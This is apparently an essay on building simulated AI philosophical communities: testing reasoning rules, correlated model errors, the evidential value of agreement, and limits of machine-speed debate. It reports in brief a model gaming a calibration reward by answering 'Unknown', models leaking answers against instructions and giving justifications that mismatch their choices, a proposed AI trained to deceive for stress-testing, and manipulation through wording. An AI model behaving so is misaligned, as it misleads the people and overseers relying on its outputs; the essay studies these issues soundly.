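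An experimenter would give AIs different sets of rules and measure how well each set does on questions with knowable answers. Shulman wants the winning set to be as small and simple as possible, because a huge rule book could list the answers. The experimenter would then train an AI to deceive people while obeying the rules, and improve the rules until they block lies but still allow honest answers. Only then would AIs apply the rules to harder subjects.

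In Bentham's Bulldog's version, the AIs differ in how much weight they give to intuitions, to simplicity, and to judgments about cases rather than general principles. These differences matter more for philosophy than most of Shulman's examples. Stating a hypothesis in advance won't help anyone decide whether to push a man off a footbridge, though the rule about switching sides might, since a consequentialist could ask whether she would accept the same kind of argument for a Kantian conclusion.

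Shulman also suggests harder tests drawn from history, such as whether a system with only the data available in 1900 could forecast quantum mechanics. These cases are more like philosophy because the evidence did not yet settle the answer. But there is only one history to draw on, and correcting an AI on one question can reveal part of the answer to another. An AI that has been corrected about quantum mechanics, for example, has also learned something about whether nuclear weapons are possible.

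Luck also matters more when there are few independent questions. Suppose 100 sets of rules are equally good, and each gives the right answer 60 percent of the time. The best score among them will be about 77 percent on 50 questions, just by chance, but less than 62 percent on 5,000.

Questions can also leak their answers. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), a language model wrote forecasting questions from news articles. Over 40 percent of the selected questions contained the answer, although the instructions forbade it, and training on the uncorrected questions made another model worse at forecasting. People who know quantum mechanics could easily leak subtler hints when they write questions about the physics of 1900.

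Models trained only on old texts avoid some of these problems. *Introducing talkie* describes a model trained on text from before 1931. After seeing a few examples, the model wrote a working function in Python, a programming language invented decades later, though in the example shown it mainly had to change a plus sign to a minus. A designer could give such a model the definition of knowledge as justified true belief, try different rules of reasoning, and see which ones help it find a counterexample.

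### Does the skill carry over?

Shulman's plan works only if the sets of rules that do best on checkable questions also tend to do well on philosophy. Let r be the correlation between the two skills, and z the winner's lead over the average on checkable questions, in standard deviations. If both skills follow a bell curve, then

expected lead in philosophy = r × z.

The best of 100 candidates scores about 2.5 standard deviations above average on the test. If r is 0.4, that candidate would be one standard deviation better than average at philosophy, and if r is zero, it would be no better than a random candidate.

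*MoReBench* (2025) gives a rough idea of r for moral reasoning. For each of a large set of moral dilemmas, professional philosophers wrote a checklist of what a good analysis should contain, and a model scored other models' answers against it. The correlations between these scores and measures of mathematics, programming, general reasoning and popularity with users ranged from −0.115 to 0.429. The models did worst on the logical process of their moral reasoning, where one would most expect mathematics to help. But all the models compared were strong reasoning models, and a narrow range of ability can hide a correlation. Mistakes in the checklists would also lower the measured correlations.

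Training experiments suggest that some skill carries over from questions with known answers to open-ended ones. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small model on 5,000 prompts each. Training on mathematics problems with checked answers raised the model's score on a test of open-ended conversation from 4.3 to 29.9. Training on open-ended requests, where a second model scored the answers by predicted human preference, raised it to 61.2. A model trained on 46 times as many checkable questions, from many subjects, reached only 30.3. Training on open-ended requests improved mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did, so skill carried over much better in that direction.

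If philosophy is like conversation in this respect, practice on checkable questions will help only up to a point. But the comparison is loose, because an AI judge scored the conversations, and a pleasing answer may contain a bad argument. Shulman would also use checkable questions mainly to choose between rules, whereas Yin and colleagues used them to train the model.

In the forecasting experiment, researchers trained a model on about 52,000 questions about the news, rewarding it for right answers and for stating its confidence accurately. Its confidence also became more accurate on three tests of knowledge and reasoning unrelated to forecasting. But those tests have answer keys too, so the result doesn't show that a philosopher's confidence would become more accurate. When the researchers rewarded the model using only a score for well-placed confidence, it answered "Unknown", with almost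 no confidence, about 40 percent of the time. A contest on checkable questions could similarly choose a philosopher who avoids mistakes by never committing to anything.

Bentham's Bulldog argues that humans already know many things they can't directly verify, such as that stars continue to exist after they leave the visible universe. A reader on Forethought's website replied that people know this from a well-supported physical theory. The reply partly supports Shulman, because it describes people trusting a method where they can't check its results after testing it where they can. But the same physical theory covers both visible and invisible stars, while no comparable theory connects a good record of forecasting elections to correct judgments about moral questions like the footbridge case. Bentham's Bulldog also concedes that reasoning may only make beliefs more consistent, in which case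 a reasoner who starts with the wrong intuitions will stay wrong.

The plan should work best where moral disputes rest on factual claims. Shulman mentions the argument that letting women into a profession would be bad because women don't want to enter it. If that were true, a ban would be pointless. He expects better reasoning to damage every political, religious and philosophical ideology to some extent.

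Another reader thought people should also ask whether the rules an AI follows are plausible in themselves. Bentham's Bulldog agreed that the tests should be supplemented, and suggested adding philosophical questions whose answers we are confident about. This would exclude some terrible philosophers, but it might also exclude some excellent ones, since a test written in 1960 might well have marked Gettier wrong for denying that justified true belief is always knowledge.

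### Can a judge recognize work better than its own?

The ladder needs graders who can recognize philosophy that is better than what they could write themselves. Bentham's Bulldog points out that it is easier to see that Parfit's philosophy is very good than to match it. That is true, but most people who admire Parfit have also heard other philosophers praise him, so their admiration may partly reflect his reputation.

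Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, tested a version of this claim with short stories. A small model wrote several stories from one prompt, compared every pair, and picked the story that won most often. If G is the average quality of a single attempt and V the average quality of the attempts the model picks, it can judge better than it writes when

V − G > 0.

According to GPT-5.2, the outside judge, this was true even when the model chose between only two stories. The gap grew with the number of stories and was larger for a larger model. This shows that a model can recognize work better than its own average, but the ladder requires recognizing work better than the model's best.

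Motwani and colleagues then trained a copy of the model on the original's preferences, keeping the original unchanged as the judge. Three professional annotators preferred the trained model's stories to the original's 70.5 percent of the time. The trained model also won 40 percent of comparisons with a model twice its size, up from 12 percent before training. A judge can therefore help train a model to outperform it, at least at fiction. The researchers did not then use the trained model as a judge, so the experiment covers only one round of this process.

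With a fixed list of criteria, the student's marks kept rising while outside assessments of its stories levelled off. When training used only one criterion, the stories improved on it, but their overall quality peaked after about 100 steps and then declined. Motwani and colleagues dealt with this by adding a new criterion every 100 steps and giving it half the weight. Philosophy graders could do the same, perhaps starting with validity and later adding fairness to opponents. However, wide appeal is probably better evidence that a story is good than that an argument is sound, since an unsound argument can still impress nearly every reader.

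Human graders may also set a poor standard. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) re-examined the philosophers' checklists from *MoReBench* and found that 44 percent of them broke the benchmark's requirement that they be general. Rewriting these raised the models' scores by an average of 18.4 points. When models wrote their own checklists, three leading models included 84 to 89 percent of the points on the philosophers' lists.

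Zhu and Lazar conclude that models are considerably better at moral reasoning than the original scores suggested. But Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model, included 86 percent of the philosophers' points, almost as many as GPT-5.4. Listing considerations seems too easy a task to distinguish a good moral philosopher from a mediocre one, who may list the right ones and then weigh them badly.

Graders can also mistake the language of good philosophy for skill at philosophy. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) reports that 13 models of very different sizes overwhelmingly used the language of the most mature stages of moral development. Some of these models gave justifications that did not match their choices. A grader could test for this by changing a case so that the candidate's stated principle requires a different action, then checking whether the candidate's choice changes.

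Even a small bias among the graders can grow as the ladder gets longer. Suppose a grader's mark is

s + t/2,

where s is a candidate's skill and t its fondness for tidy principles. The two traits are unrelated and vary equally. The best-marked of four candidates becomes the next grader, and four new candidates vary around it as before. Each generation then gains about 0.92 standard deviations in skill and 0.46 in fondness for tidy principles. After ten generations, the philosophers are far more skilful, but their taste for tidiness has also grown by 4.6 standard deviations. Telling graders to reward skill and ignore agreement won't prevent this if they think that tidiness is part of skill.

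### More than one winner

If Shulman's test produces a single winner and the designer gives the winner's rules to every member, the community loses the differences it was supposed to preserve. Bentham's Bulldog suggests combining the views of several top performers, so that the result doesn't depend on one system's quirks. This preserves differences that don't affect test scores, but reasoners who do well on the same test will tend to share whatever the test rewards.

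If intuitions about particular cases are a poor guide in physics and forecasting, the ten of 100 reasoners who do best in those fields may all give such intuitions little weight. They might agree that one should push the man off the footbridge, even if 60 of the original 100 would have refused. This would be diversity collapse, because the reasoners who shared the intuition were removed for doing worse at physics and forecasting, without anyone having given an argument against it.

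A designer could instead use the test as a qualifying exam. Reasoners who make invalid inferences or are wildly overconfident would fail, and everyone else would join the community regardless of rank. The designer could also take the few highest scorers from each philosophical school. If the ranking is accurate, either method produces a less skilled community than taking the top scorers overall, but the loss is smaller when the test is short, because much of the ranking is then due to luck.

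Designers can also test whole communities this way. Shulman judges a rule for journals, accepting studies in advance, by its results. A designer could similarly give the same open mathematical problems to two communities, one with a review gate and one without, and see which makes more mistakes. However, following the majority often improves accuracy on questions with known answers, so choosing the most accurate community could mean choosing a conformist one, which might do badly at philosophy.

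### When there may be no answer key

Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), raises the deeper difficulty that in ethics, and perhaps elsewhere, there may be no single correct way to extend familiar concepts to unfamiliar cases. He sees much of philosophy as doing this, as when philosophers ask whether Smith knows who will get the job. People who ask whether they may use pigs in medical experiments, for example, may want an answer that extends their moral practices in their own way, even though they can't say exactly what that way is. Teaching an AI to give such answers might be more like bringing it up in a culture than teaching it science.

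If so, two reasoners could get every checkable question right and still disagree about the pigs, and one of them might extend our concepts in ways we would reject. Carlsmith expects advanced AIs to be able to work out how humans would extend a concept. He worries more about whether they would be disposed to extend it that way themselves. We can learn little about that disposition from an exam in mathematics or forecasting.

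His main example is manipulation. An AI may be able to predict that a person will give opposite answers depending on how it words a question. It then has to decide which wording respects the person's autonomy. A forecasting test would reward the AI for predicting both answers correctly, but a manipulator needs the same ability. Asking the person how to proceed doesn't solve the problem, because the AI would have to choose how to word that question too.

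Bentham's Bulldog has a partial reply. If moral truth depends on what people would value under ideal conditions, an AI can try to predict those values, and its predictions can be checked. Experimenters could have it predict what a group will think about the pigs after a month of reading and discussion, then see whether it was right. But a month is far from ideal reflection, and people who read the same books in a different order might reach different conclusions. Carlsmith also allows that different people would endorse different ways of reflecting. His worry has less force for questions whose answers don't depend on human attitudes, such as whether God exists, and Shulman's plan may have a better chance there.

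Carlsmith thinks checkable skills, such as the logic of mathematics and the calibration of good forecasters, are probably useful in philosophy. He would add examples of people using philosophy to decide real cases, along with the best human judges available. The ladder has an advantage because humans do the first grading, and they already extend concepts in human ways. To stop later generations from drifting, human philosophers could keep grading a sample of cases at every step. But they could only grade cases they understood, and Carlsmith expects some of the hardest questions about manipulation to be too complicated for an AI to explain to them.

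## When agreement among simulated philosophers is evidence

Suppose 1,000 simulated philosophers have argued about free will for many rounds, and 800 of them now think that people have it. No experiment can show whether the 800 are right, so readers have to judge how much evidence the agreement itself provides.

### Condorcet's theorem

The best reason for trusting the 800 is Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, which Arvan and colleagues used to argue for open review. It applies when voters choose between two answers, each voter is right more than half the time, and their votes are independent. If each voter is right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right about 75 percent of the time with 11 voters and about 98 percent of the time with 101.

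Keeping the voters apart does not make them independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) notes that people who never influence one another still tend to err together when something has influenced them all, such as a lying witness whom the whole jury believes. For copies of one model, their shared weights are such a common cause. The entry describes a more realistic theorem, in which common causes sometimes mislead most of the voters. Larger groups still do better than smaller ones, but their reliability only approaches the probability that the common causes favour the correct answer (causes that favour neither answer count half).

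Suppose a model's training biases it toward the right answer on 70 percent of philosophical questions and toward a wrong answer on the rest. Each copy answers correctly 80 percent of the time on the first group of questions and 20 percent of the time on the second. One copy is then right on 62 percent of all questions, and the majority of a million copies is right on 70 percent. The vote splits about 80 to 20 on every question, whether the majority is right or wrong. If the 800 philosophers are copies of this model, the size of their majority is therefore no evidence of whether they are right.

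### Counting independent voices

Statisticians describe this loss by asking how many independent members would be as informative as the correlated ones. Let r be the average correlation between two members' errors. The average of n members' errors then has a variance 1 + (n − 1)r times as large as it would have if the errors were independent, so the group is worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent members. With r = 0.3, ten members count as about 2.7 and a thousand as about 3.3. However many join, the number never exceeds 1/r. In the example of the million copies, r is about 0.32, so they count as about three. Three independent voters who were each right 62 percent of the time would have a correct majority on 68 percent of questions, almost as many as the million copies.

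Hossain and colleagues caution that the formula measures lost information and does not predict how accurate a majority will be. The average correlation can also hide the pattern of errors. When a few members share a blind spot that the others lack, the average may fall while the majority becomes less reliable.

### How alike models' mistakes are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. On another set, the figure was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent by chance. Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, shared more errors. Two models sold by different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same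 answer on 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong, so a designer who buys from two companies may still get near-copies of the same model.

Other researchers have measured r itself. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, had 15 open models estimate quantities. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked judges from seven model families whether one sentence follows from another. Hossain and colleagues had their judges choose the better of two responses.

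| Members | Average error correlation | Count as | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 copies of one open model | 0.91 | 1.1 | Fortuna and Bertalanič |
| 30 members on different open models | 0.59 | 1.7 | Fortuna and Bertalanič |
| 9 judges from seven families | 0.39 | 2.2 | Kohli |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 | Hossain and colleagues |
| 6 leading models and 5 small open ones | 0.19 | 3.8 | Hossain and colleagues |

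Better models seem to make more similar errors. Kim and colleagues found this even after allowing for company and architecture, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern using a measure that corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. Hossain and colleagues' three leading models were each right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but they all made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Adding weaker models can make a group more independent but its majority less accurate. When five weaker models were added to six leading ones, the number of independent voices doubled, but the enlarged group's majority was right 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 93.3 percent for the majority of the three leading models alone.

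Kohli's task is the closest to philosophy because it involves judging whether a conclusion follows. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, compared with about 0.02 percent for independent judges. Unanimity was still some evidence of a correct answer, since the majority was wrong 37 percent of the time when anyone dissented. Having the judges reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46. Kohli estimates that ten human judges would count as four to six independent ones, about twice as many as the models. But the "right" answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, and some sentences were ambiguous.

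Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, question what such correlations mean, since models may fail together simply because some questions are hard. When they allowed for difficulty, most of the excess agreement in Kim and colleagues' data disappeared, and some of it turned slightly negative. But they inferred a question's difficulty from how many models got it wrong, so they could not tell a hard question from a blind spot that every model shares. Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, and found that it explained at most about a third of the gap between the panel and independent voters. For someone reading a verdict, the dispute matters less than it seems, because explaining the correlation does not make the majority right. In the example of the million copies, the votes are independent once one knows which answer the training favors, but the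 majority is still wrong on 30 percent of questions.

Agreement is better evidence when there are many ways to be wrong. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had one model write twelve solutions to each of 30 competition problems in mathematics. Choosing that model's most frequent answer gave 37 percent correct. Choosing the answer on which different models, working separately, most often agreed gave 57 percent, the most that any method could have got from those solutions. The different models' wrong answers scattered, while their right answers coincided. Liu calculates how often all M members will agree on the same wrong answer as

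(chance that all M err) × s^M,

where s is the chance that a member who errs picks the most popular wrong answer. If four members all err on 20 percent of questions, they agree on a wrong answer 0.2 percent of the time when s is 0.3, and 13 percent of the time when s is 0.9. Liu observed such agreement on none of the problems in two mathematics competitions, on 3 percent of graduate science questions and on 14 percent of questions in a broad ten-option test.

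The question "Do people have free will?" has only one wrong answer, so s is 1. A designer would learn more by asking members separately for the worst flaw in a new argument. If the same hidden premise appears in answers from several different models, that is unlikely to be a coincidence, though the models may all have been trained to look for it.

### Why the members agree

By Bayes's rule, agreement multiplies the odds that a view is true by

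P(agreement if the view is true) / P(agreement if it is false).

If copies would agree on a view 90 percent of the time if it were true and 80 percent of the time if it were false, their agreement should raise a reader's confidence from 50 percent to only 53. If the figures for a varied community are 60 and 10 percent, its agreement should raise the reader's confidence from 50 percent to 86. Nobody can measure these probabilities for a view about free will, but a designer can find out whether the members agree because of a good argument, a shared prior or pressure to conform.

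| Test | If an argument persuaded them | If they share a prior | If they conformed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask fresh members in private, before they read anything | Many disagree | They already agree | Many disagree |
| Remove the key argument and rerun | Agreement weakens | Little changes | Little changes |
| Circulate the arguments but hide who holds which view | Agreement survives | Agreement survives | Agreement weakens |
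| Change only the random seeds, which affect the sampling | The same view wins | The same view wins | Different views may win |
| Rerun with differently trained models | The same view wins | Another view may win | Different views may win |

Members may know the removed argument from their training. They may also think of it again themselves, which would speak in its favour. Removing an argument shows only that it was persuasive, and Hao and colleagues cite earlier work in which logically flawed text misled models by imitating valid reasoning. The designer can therefore introduce a flaw into the argument and see whether it still persuades members. In the case of the ten coins, suppose that Jones does get the job. Smith's belief is then no longer true by luck, so the case is no longer a counterexample. Members who still give up the definition after reading this version are responding to something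 other than its logic.

Rewording the question is a poor test of whether agreement among simulated philosophers is evidence, because a prior they share can produce the same answer however the question is worded. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that paraphrasing all 18 items of a questionnaire hardly changed the average scores of eight models, but answers that stable may still be wrong.

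The members' sealed first drafts are the most useful evidence for detecting conformity. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that three rounds of debate reduced the spread of a team's estimates by 93 percent but left their shared error almost unchanged, so the later agreement added almost no evidence that the estimates were right. Detecting conformity from a model's internal activity is harder. Ni and Zou first tried to read a member's private answer directly from this activity after a coordinator had told the member what to report, but in 1,000 cases their method never ranked the member's own answer first. They had more success looking for the premise behind the answer. A designer might likewise check whether a member who has dropped an objection still internally represents the case it was based on.

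### What the community should hand over

A single verdict is convenient for someone who has to act, but it can discard the right answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) describes a test on which the majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time and the best single model 90.5 percent. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer. Some of those right answers were probably lucky guesses, since the questions were multiple choice. But models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time, which made it easy for them to outvote the models that were right.

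A distribution of views at least shows that someone dissented, but the designer partly chose the numbers. If 900 members run on one model and 100 on another, a 90 to 10 percent split may mean only that the two models disagree. The community should therefore report the shares separately for each model and school, both before and after discussion. Dai's statistics over simulated civilizations have the same problem if the civilizations resemble one another. To discount such blocs, Hossain and colleagues tested ranking verdicts by the number of supporters outside a group known to share a bias. This helped when the bias was confined to that group. On eight sets of factual questions, however, their procedure for finding the best rule selected an ordinary majority vote every time.

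A map of the arguments shows which premises the schools disagree about. Suppose three equally large schools are discussing free will. The first thinks that free will requires only acting for reasons, and that people do act for reasons. The second accepts the definition but thinks people mostly invent their reasons afterwards. The third accepts that people act for reasons but thinks that free will also requires choices that nothing determines, and that people never make such choices. Two thirds of the community accept the first school's definition and two thirds accept that people act for reasons, yet two thirds deny that people have free will. Voting on the premises therefore gives the opposite answer from voting on the conclusion. The map shows that the two schools that deny free will reject different premises. The second disagrees with the first about a question for psychologists, and the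 third disagrees with it about what "free" means.

A map of a debate leaves out the premises that nobody disputes. In 1960, a map of the debate about knowledge would not have shown the assumption that justified true belief is enough for knowledge, which Gettier later exposed, because no school had thought to deny it. The mapmaker should also list the premises that every school accepts without argument and ask a differently trained model to attack them.

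A minority report lets dissenters state their best argument in their own words. It suits mistakes that one member can find and others can check, such as an invalid step. *Minority Sentinel* describes the obstacle as extracting the right answer from a disagreement, since debate alone often adds little. But a thousand members will produce many odd objections by chance, and a reader can't study them all. The editor could print the objections that survived a reply or that members on different models found independently, and say how many of the dissenters were copies. The number of signatures matters less than in a vote, since one good counterexample is enough to refute a general claim.

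### When disagreement lasts

A simulated community of philosophers may never agree. A post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2026) says that every significant philosophical subject has seen credible disagreement for millennia, and that people who expect research to accumulate "important truths" misunderstand what philosophy is for. Others expect artificial philosophers to keep adding possible answers instead of settling on one. Bentham's Bulldog is more hopeful and would trust differently built AIs on the subjects where they converge. The essay suggests that enough competence in philosophy may let AIs see that certain moral theories are true, just as a certain competence in biology lets people see that evolution is true, but biologists had fossils and experiments to help them agree.

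Lasting disagreement can have several causes. Sometimes the question is ambiguous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an election in which some voters ask who would best serve the public good and others ask who would best satisfy citizens' preferences. Dividing the question in two may end the dispute. Sometimes an answer exists, but even all the available evidence doesn't settle it, as when a jury can't tell whether a defendant is guilty. Adding members won't help in that case. There may also be no answer. Jury theorems assume there is a fact that was settled before the group began to deliberate. A society could have constructed that fact, so the theorems don't require moral truths to be independent of people. But if, as Carlsmith suspects, our moral practices have no single correct extension to a new case, the members have no single correct answer to converge on.

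The community may also stay divided over free will because it is unable to find the answer. To check this, the designer could train members only on old texts, then ask them questions that divided people at the time but were later settled by proof or experiment. If the members stay divided on those questions too, their division over free will is weak evidence about whether that question has an answer.

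Finally, the designer may have caused the disagreement by telling the Kantians to remain Kantians. Removing all persona prompts would be a bad test of this, because the members would fall back on their shared prior and agree for that reason. A better test would keep the prompts but let members leave a school when an argument persuades them, and record which argument it was. If many members leave and the schools keep their sizes only because the program assigns replacements, the final distribution reflects the designer's quotas rather than the state of the argument.

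## Which mechanisms survive machine speed

If a simulated community thinks 1,000 times as fast as a human one, a dispute that would last a century among human philosophers could last about 37 days. A person who reads as fast as human philosophers think can follow a thousandth of what one member produces. Finished papers are easier to keep up with, because they take much less time to read than to write. But if 1,000 members each write two papers per simulated year, about 5,500 new papers appear every real day, and someone who reads ten a day reads one in 550.

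Nobody appears to have run simulated philosophers on this scale, but AI systems have produced comparable amounts of text while doing mathematics. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how about 10,000 agents spent 88 hours finding a proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down. They wrote roughly 130 billion tokens, which would take one person about 3,000 years to read full time. The volume came mostly from the number of agents, since each wrote on average only about seven times as fast as a person reads. A thousand philosophers can likewise look for objections at the same time, but each reply has to wait for the objection it answers, so long debates speed up only if each member thinks faster.

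The pace of objections, replies and reviews is limited only by computing speed. Other corrections depend on something outside the community, such as a scientific discovery, the results of living by a doctrine, people who grew up differently, or a human reader. The table gives rough durations for some of these.

| What a correction waits for | Time outside | Time inside at a speed-up of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
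| One person's week of reading | 7 days | 19 years |
| A survey of human philosophers | 3 months | 250 years |
| The outcome of a one-year forecast | 1 year | 1,000 years |
| A large physics experiment | 10 years | 10,000 years |
| A generation raised under a new doctrine | 25 years | 25,000 years |

Faster thinking doesn't shorten these waits. Suppose that, of the time human philosophers take to correct some mistake, they spend a twentieth waiting for the outside world. At a speed-up of 1,000, a simulated community corrects the mistake only about 20 times sooner, because

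1 / (0.05 + 0.95/1,000) ≈ 20.

The blogger dynomight (2026), who does mathematics, reports a mild version of this in *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*. AI can often do in minutes what used to take hours, but it has made dynomight only about 50 percent more productive, much as a faster plane doesn't shorten the trip to the airport.

The members keep arguing while they wait for discoveries from outside. If human philosophers exchange papers twice a year and learn something relevant from outside every five years, they hold ten rounds of debate between discoveries. Simulated philosophers running 1,000 times faster would hold 10,000.

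### Does philosophy need the world?

This would hardly matter if philosophers could find everything they need by thinking. Bentham's Bulldog argues that philosophy is mostly a priori, since nobody has to do an experiment to find the right answer to Newcomb's problem. Bentham's Bulldog also expects that once there are very many capable AIs, the crucial delays will come from dealing with the physical world, so philosophy should advance faster than the experimental sciences. Gettier's paper fits this picture, because he needed no new facts and a fast community could have found his counterexample within hours of starting.

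A claim may need no experiment to justify it, but people may still need one to notice that it is false. Kant held that we know a priori that space obeys Euclid's geometry. In the nineteenth century, mathematicians worked out consistent alternatives without experiments. But it took Einstein's theory of gravity, and observations such as the 1919 measurements of starlight bending near the sun, to persuade most people that actual space isn't Euclidean. A simulated community that knew only what people knew in 1900 could have weighed the alternative geometries against Kant's view for a thousand simulated years without the evidence that settled the question.

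In ethics and politics, the missing evidence is often somebody's experience. Plato proposed in the *Republic* that the rulers of his ideal city should raise their children in common. Philosophers can argue about this indefinitely. Many Israeli kibbutzim raised children in communal houses for decades, then gave up the practice, partly because parents wanted their children at home at night. Such trials, which Mill called "experiments of living", can show a doctrine's defenders a drawback they had overlooked or underrated, though they don't prove the doctrine wrong.

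A defender of the a priori view could reply that models have read about the kibbutzim. Bentham's Bulldog makes a similar reply to the worry that an AI that can't feel pain might not see why pain is bad. AIs trained on human writing will probably pick up many human judgments, and if that isn't enough, people could build conscious AIs for moral reflection. But human writing contains only judgments people have already made. After a few hundred simulated years, the members may be discussing ways of life that no human has tried, so their training won't include anyone's reaction to living that way.

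The a priori argument is therefore strongest for invalid steps and overlooked cases, and weakest for trade-offs between principles and intuitions, where people often change their minds after seeing how a principle works in practice.

### Shulman and Dai on self-correction

In an online exchange with Dai, Shulman said more broadly that AI aligned with its users' aims would let people intensify many of the processes that make science and prediction markets self-correcting, if imperfectly. AIs could run these processes very cheaply and in parallel on every kind of question, including philosophical ones. He mentioned consistency checks, cross-examination, sets of test questions and forecasting. If people can make these methods work, he expects opinions to converge strongly.

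Speed helps some of Shulman's methods more than others. Consistency checks and cross-examination are limited only by computation. Test questions run out unless people keep writing new ones, and forecasts can't be scored until the events happen. Running many forecasters in parallel helps somewhat, because 10,000 of them can make different one-year predictions and learn 10,000 outcomes a year later. But they can't use those outcomes to improve a second set of forecasts until that year has passed.

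Dai replied that Shulman had not described these ideas in enough detail to judge, and that new ideas in this area often fail. He added that people understand how science works much better than how philosophy works, and that the two at least look different. He thought it would be suspicious if the same AI methods suited both equally well.

Another participant suggested that both might depend on intelligence and careful thinking, and pointed out that Dai is good at philosophy as well as programming and cryptography. Dai answered that cryptographers have to be intelligent and careful to survive in their field, but most are not especially good philosophers. He suspected that philosophy also requires good intuitions, such as a sense that a question is worth asking, though he could not say much more about them.

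The philosopher Timothy Williamson takes nearly the opposite view, that philosophy is a science, like mathematics, and differs from the other sciences no more than they differ from one another. Dai challenges people who think this to produce a philosophical counterpart to Solomonoff induction, a mathematical model of ideal learning that favours simple explanations of the data. Nobody has one, but that doesn't show that philosophers can't correct their mistakes, since scientists corrected theirs for centuries before anyone proposed Solomonoff induction.

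A more practical objection in that debate is that philosophical mistakes may get no corrective feedback. If AIs decided that 2 + 2 = 5, they would soon find that nothing they built worked, but they may never run into anything that stops them from holding a mistaken moral doctrine. Even if Williamson is right about philosophy's methods, Shulman's proposal would increase the number of arguments much faster than the amount of feedback.

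### Proof checkers keep pace

Mathematicians have a way to catch errors that is as fast as the AI systems. After OpenAI's agents found their proof, another model took 17 hours to rewrite and verify it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of agents wrote a proof of the theorem in Lean in 11 days. In 1993, several mathematicians spent two months checking Andrew Wiles's original attempt before a reviewer's question exposed a gap, which took Wiles a year to repair.

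Lean is useful partly because it isn't another copy of the model. Even if an agent persuaded 10,000 colleagues to accept an invalid step, Lean would still reject it. People must still check that the statement in Lean means what they intended, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* points out. This is fairly easy for Fermat's Last Theorem, because the statement is short.

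Mathematicians still can't read as fast as AI systems write. In The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero*, Tao compares AI to cars, which clogged streets built for people and carriages. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. According to Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), OpenAI's models spent an average of three hours on each result. A mathematician who studied one manuscript a week would need about 14 years to read them all.

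DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, call the release "industrial pollution" because they think a theorem joins shared knowledge only after people have read, criticized and generalized it. Benjamin Friedman, who wrote the Proofs and Prompts essay, believes results that Lean has verified, but considers that belief an appeal to authority until he has studied the proof himself. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Kevin Buzzard, who holds a five-year grant to formalize the same theorem, says we learn nothing about mathematics from the result. These critics mostly object that people don't understand the proofs, whereas philosophers would also have to worry about correctness.

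Lean could confirm that Smith's conclusion about the man with ten coins follows from his belief about Jones, but not that Smith lacks knowledge. That would require a definition of "knowledge", which is what the dispute is about. One participant in the debate over Dai's views compares philosophy with chess, where checking that a move is the best one can be as hard as finding it, because the answer depends on every possible reply. Whether a philosophical argument succeeds may similarly depend on objections nobody has made yet.

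Without a checker, philosophers can use only something like the first half of the method that the mathematician Idrissi (2026) describes in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*. He gives a promising argument to two or three other models, asks them what is wrong with it, and then reads it critically himself. He doesn't take the models' agreement as conclusive, since their errors aren't independent. At a speed-up of 1,000, hardly any argument would get a critical reading from a human.

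### A thousand rounds without news

In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) had groups of three copies of the same model converse for 1,000 rounds with no set topic, task or outside information. They tested five models, including GPT-5.6-Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The groups kept using new words, but their messages stayed close in meaning to what they had said at the start. A measure of the number of topics they discussed fell from about 2.4 in the first 100 rounds to 1.6 in the last 100.

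Kong and colleagues also gave models the opening questions of six Reddit discussions and compared equal amounts of text from the models and the humans. On a version of the Vendi score that runs up to 1, the human discussions scored 0.56 and the models' 0.25. More people took part in the human discussions, but a clear difference remained after adjusting for this.

Thirteen kinds of intervention failed to widen the conversations reliably. These included mixing models from different companies and using detailed personas based on the Wikipedia biographies of scholars such as Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of science. Raising the temperature from the lowest setting to the highest made one model's vocabulary 36 times as large but narrowed its range of meaning. Training a model to seek variety produced gibberish. Adding unrelated passages to the prompts every 30 rounds changed the conversation only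 briefly. But the program didn't store those passages in the agents' memories, so news that members could look up later might have a more lasting effect.

Conformity doesn't seem to be the main reason conversations between models narrow. Kong and colleagues reduced one model's tendency to agree by 58 percent, and its conversations stayed just as narrow. A single model responding to its own earlier text also narrowed in much the same way. A member of a simulated community may therefore stop exploring even without pressure from a majority.

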